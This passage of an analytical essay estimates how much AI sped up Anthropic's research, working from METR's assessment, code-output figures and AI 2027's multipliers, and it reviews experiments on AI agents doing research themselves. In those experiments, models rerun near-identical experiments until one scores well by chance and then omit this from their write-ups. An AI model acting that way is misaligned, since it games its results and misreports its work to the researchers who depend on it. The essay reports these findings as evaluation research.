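The assumption that new code is worth as much as old code is weaker. In the first METR trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI has inflated Anthropic's code by the same factor, the company's real output has grown only 4.4-fold. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code more than important code. Together, the two adjustments lower the estimated increase in research output to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

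Other factors would raise the estimate. For example, if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83x becomes 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Research output still isn't progress, because the extra work competes for the same chips. Kwa applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, which turns 2.83x into a multiplier of about 1.8. The same two formulas can be applied to Anthropic's figures for earlier quarters:

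| Quarter | Code per contributor | Research output | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x |

The value for the first quarter of 2026 is close to the 1.5x that AI 2027 gives for early 2026, even after adjusting for wordier code, which lowers it to about 1.4x. Both numbers are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by well under a factor of two. Anthropic said the gains were mostly in engineering execution, with less effect on research judgement.

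Under these formulas, if AI helped only with writing code, each researcher would have to produce about 350 times as much code as before AI for a company to reach a multiplier of 5. A company that reaches 5x will almost certainly also use AI for other work, or change how it uses its chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI has reported that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so the increase shows that researchers use AI more, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

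### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The published measurement closest to the progress multiplier is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

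The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1x to 2.9x. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3x or 3x.

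Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the estimate for Anthropic alone is more reliable.

An acceleration could also have causes other than AI doing research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But new training methods might explain part of it. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February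 2025, so METR's comparison period includes about a year of the slower trend. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Seeing that evidence would not have settled the matter, since much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

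But Anthropic's private estimates were similar to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

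The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Turning twice as fast into a multiplier

METR measured total progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs. If compute normally accounts for half of progress and keeps growing at its usual pace, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it raises total progress from 1 to 1.8, which implies a software multiplier of 2.6.

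| Acceleration of total progress | Multiplier if AI caused all of it | Multiplier if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's plausible range) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2x (METR's main estimate) | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3x (high end of METR's plausible range) | 5 | 4.2 |

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, makes a similar conversion. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because AI's share is uncertain. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so she squares these numbers and finds that staff would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

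She then raises this to about 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring and chip purchases grow at about the same rate as before, so they no longer keep up with the increasing difficulty of the research. Without AI, Anthropic would now progress more slowly than in 2024. The multiplier compares Anthropic's current progress with what it would be today without AI, so it should be somewhat higher than a comparison with the past suggests. Under Cotra's assumptions, staff who work ten times as fast produce a multiplier of √10, or about 3.2.

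This is well above the 1.8x that Kwa's estimate implies for the second quarter of the year. Some of the difference may be because Anthropic had stronger models by October. Kwa's 2.83x also leaves out any help with work other than coding, but for such help alone to raise it to 10x, AI would have to make the rest of a researcher's work about 12 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in April about research judgement. Either AI became much more useful outside coding within a few months, or part of the measured acceleration has some other cause.

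The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about whether events are ahead of AI 2027. The code-based estimates are close to the scenario's pace. Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario, whose multiplier doesn't reach 3 until January 2027. He is right if AI caused most of the acceleration over the whole year since October 2025. If other causes explain much of the early acceleration and the multiplier was about 2.6 by October 2026, Anthropic was roughly on the scenario's schedule.

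The benchmarks add an uncertainty that no conversion can remove, because they mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve faster on these than on messier work. AI 2027's multiplier is meant to cover all the algorithmic progress leading to the next milestone, including progress in choosing experiments.

### What this means for the coder's 5x

Anthropic's AIs in 2026 were probably not yet superhuman coders. As recently as April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was mid-2028. If Anthropic's AIs already provide a multiplier of 2.6, a superhuman coder should provide more. This is evidence against the values of about 2x obtained by scaling down Kokotajlo and Lifland's five factors, and it supports their 5x better than their own calculation does.

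The evidence isn't strong enough to confirm the 5x multiplier for an SC. With METR's estimate for all developers, the measured multiplier would be only about 1.6, so an SC's could still be well below 5. Anthropic's employees also use AI for everything it is good at, including suggesting ideas and interpreting results, so part of a measured 2.6x could come from abilities that an SC doesn't need.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding supports the forecast more than it supports a version of Amdahl's law in which other work caps the speedup at 2x. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

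### Whether AIs can do research without people

The 25x multiplier applies to an AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher. In two experiments in 2026, AIs did much worse than people on complete research projects.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

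By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After similar training times, it achieved 15% of the gain, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. A researcher using such an AI would have to check all its results, which would cancel some of the time saved.

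Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the published method, but still did not match the original. Owen and Bye conclude that AIs have trouble both having ideas and carrying them out. This also matters for the superhuman coder, because implementing a known method is the part of research it is supposed to have mastered.

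The second experiment found a wider gap between the agents' engineering and their judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

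The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents chose directions much like those of the human authors, then rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both spent less than half of the $3,000.

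Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models. Some of the problems, such as ignoring a page limit or misjudging the time left, look easier to fix than poor judgement about what would answer a question.

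These results support the order of AI 2027's milestones, in which AIs master implementation before selection. They don't test the 25x multiplier, which depends mostly on how much plentiful labour can do with scarce chips, because neither experiment varied the amount of labour or chips.

The current use of AI inside companies also falls far short of the conditions for the 25x multiplier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 overview, describes AIs that run experiments and in some projects propose their own, while people still set research priorities and judge the results. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Both accounts can be true if those few decisions are the important ones.

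The 250x and 2,000x speedups can't be measured yet. Both apply to AIs far better than the best human experts, and even in P-Zero Research's preliminary results, Opus 5 only matches human experts at research taste.
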